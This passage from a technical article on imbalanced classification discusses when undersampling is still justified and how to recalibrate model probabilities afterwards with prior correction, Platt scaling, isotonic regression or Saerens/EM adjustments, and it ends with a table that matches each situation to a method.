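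### Reasons that remain for undersampling

The strongest remaining reason to undersample is the time it takes to fit a complex model to millions of rows. Phelps and colleagues point out that the calibrator adds little to that time, because it has one input and the full data are usually available for fitting it.

Undersampling for speed doesn't require balancing the classes. The company could keep 20 legitimate payments for every fraud, which leaves 21,000 rows instead of 100,000. The weight ratio is then about 5 instead of 99, so a mistake in the model's outputs near 1 does much less harm after the correction. *Tipping the Balance* and the two simulation studies tested only full balance, so their results may overstate the harm from milder undersampling.

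Resampling may be worthwhile in particular cases because it improves the ranking. In *Tipping the Balance*, undersampling raised the AUC of a random forest from 0.88 to 0.91 on 3.7 million blood-sugar measurements from intensive care, 1.8 percent of them dangerously low. This was the paper's only improvement of this kind. The precision-recall AUC, which gives more weight to the highest-ranked cases, fell from 0.22 to 0.19, so the gain came from cases ranked lower than those most alarm systems would flag. A fair test of such a gain compares the resampled model with an untreated one that has had the same tuning and the same calibrator. Liu recalibrated only the SMOTE models, so that comparison doesn't show whether SMOTE added anything. Their calibration error was 0.021 with Platt scaling, against 0.052 for untreated models without it.

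Sometimes the user has no choice, because someone else resampled the data, or because collecting negatives is expensive, as in case-control studies.

### Which method fits which situation

The numbers of positives in this table are rough guides, based on the standard errors and the simulation above.

| Situation | Method |
|---|---|
| The full data are small enough to train on | Train on the data as given and set the threshold from the costs |
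| Only the ranking matters | Use the raw outputs |
| Undersampled data, logistic regression or an early-stopped network, fewer than about 100 held-out positives | Prior correction with the known w |
| The same models with a few hundred held-out positives | Logit Platt scaling, keeping the prior correction if the slope and intercept agree with it |
| Forest or boosted trees after undersampling | Logit Platt scaling, or ordinary Platt scaling if the outputs are too close to 0.5 |
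| Trees after SMOTE, duplication or class weights, or a network trained until it fits every label | Logit Platt scaling or beta calibration, without the prior correction |
| Thousands of held-out positives and an error of unknown shape | Logit Platt scaling with a GAM, or isotonic regression |
| Unknown w, but some labelled cases with natural proportions | Logit Platt scaling, or only its intercept if positives are very few |
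| No labelled cases with natural proportions, but a known base rate | Saerens formula, after calibration on held-out training data |
| No labelled cases with natural proportions and an unknown base rate | EM on unlabelled cases, after the same calibration, if only the class proportions have changed |
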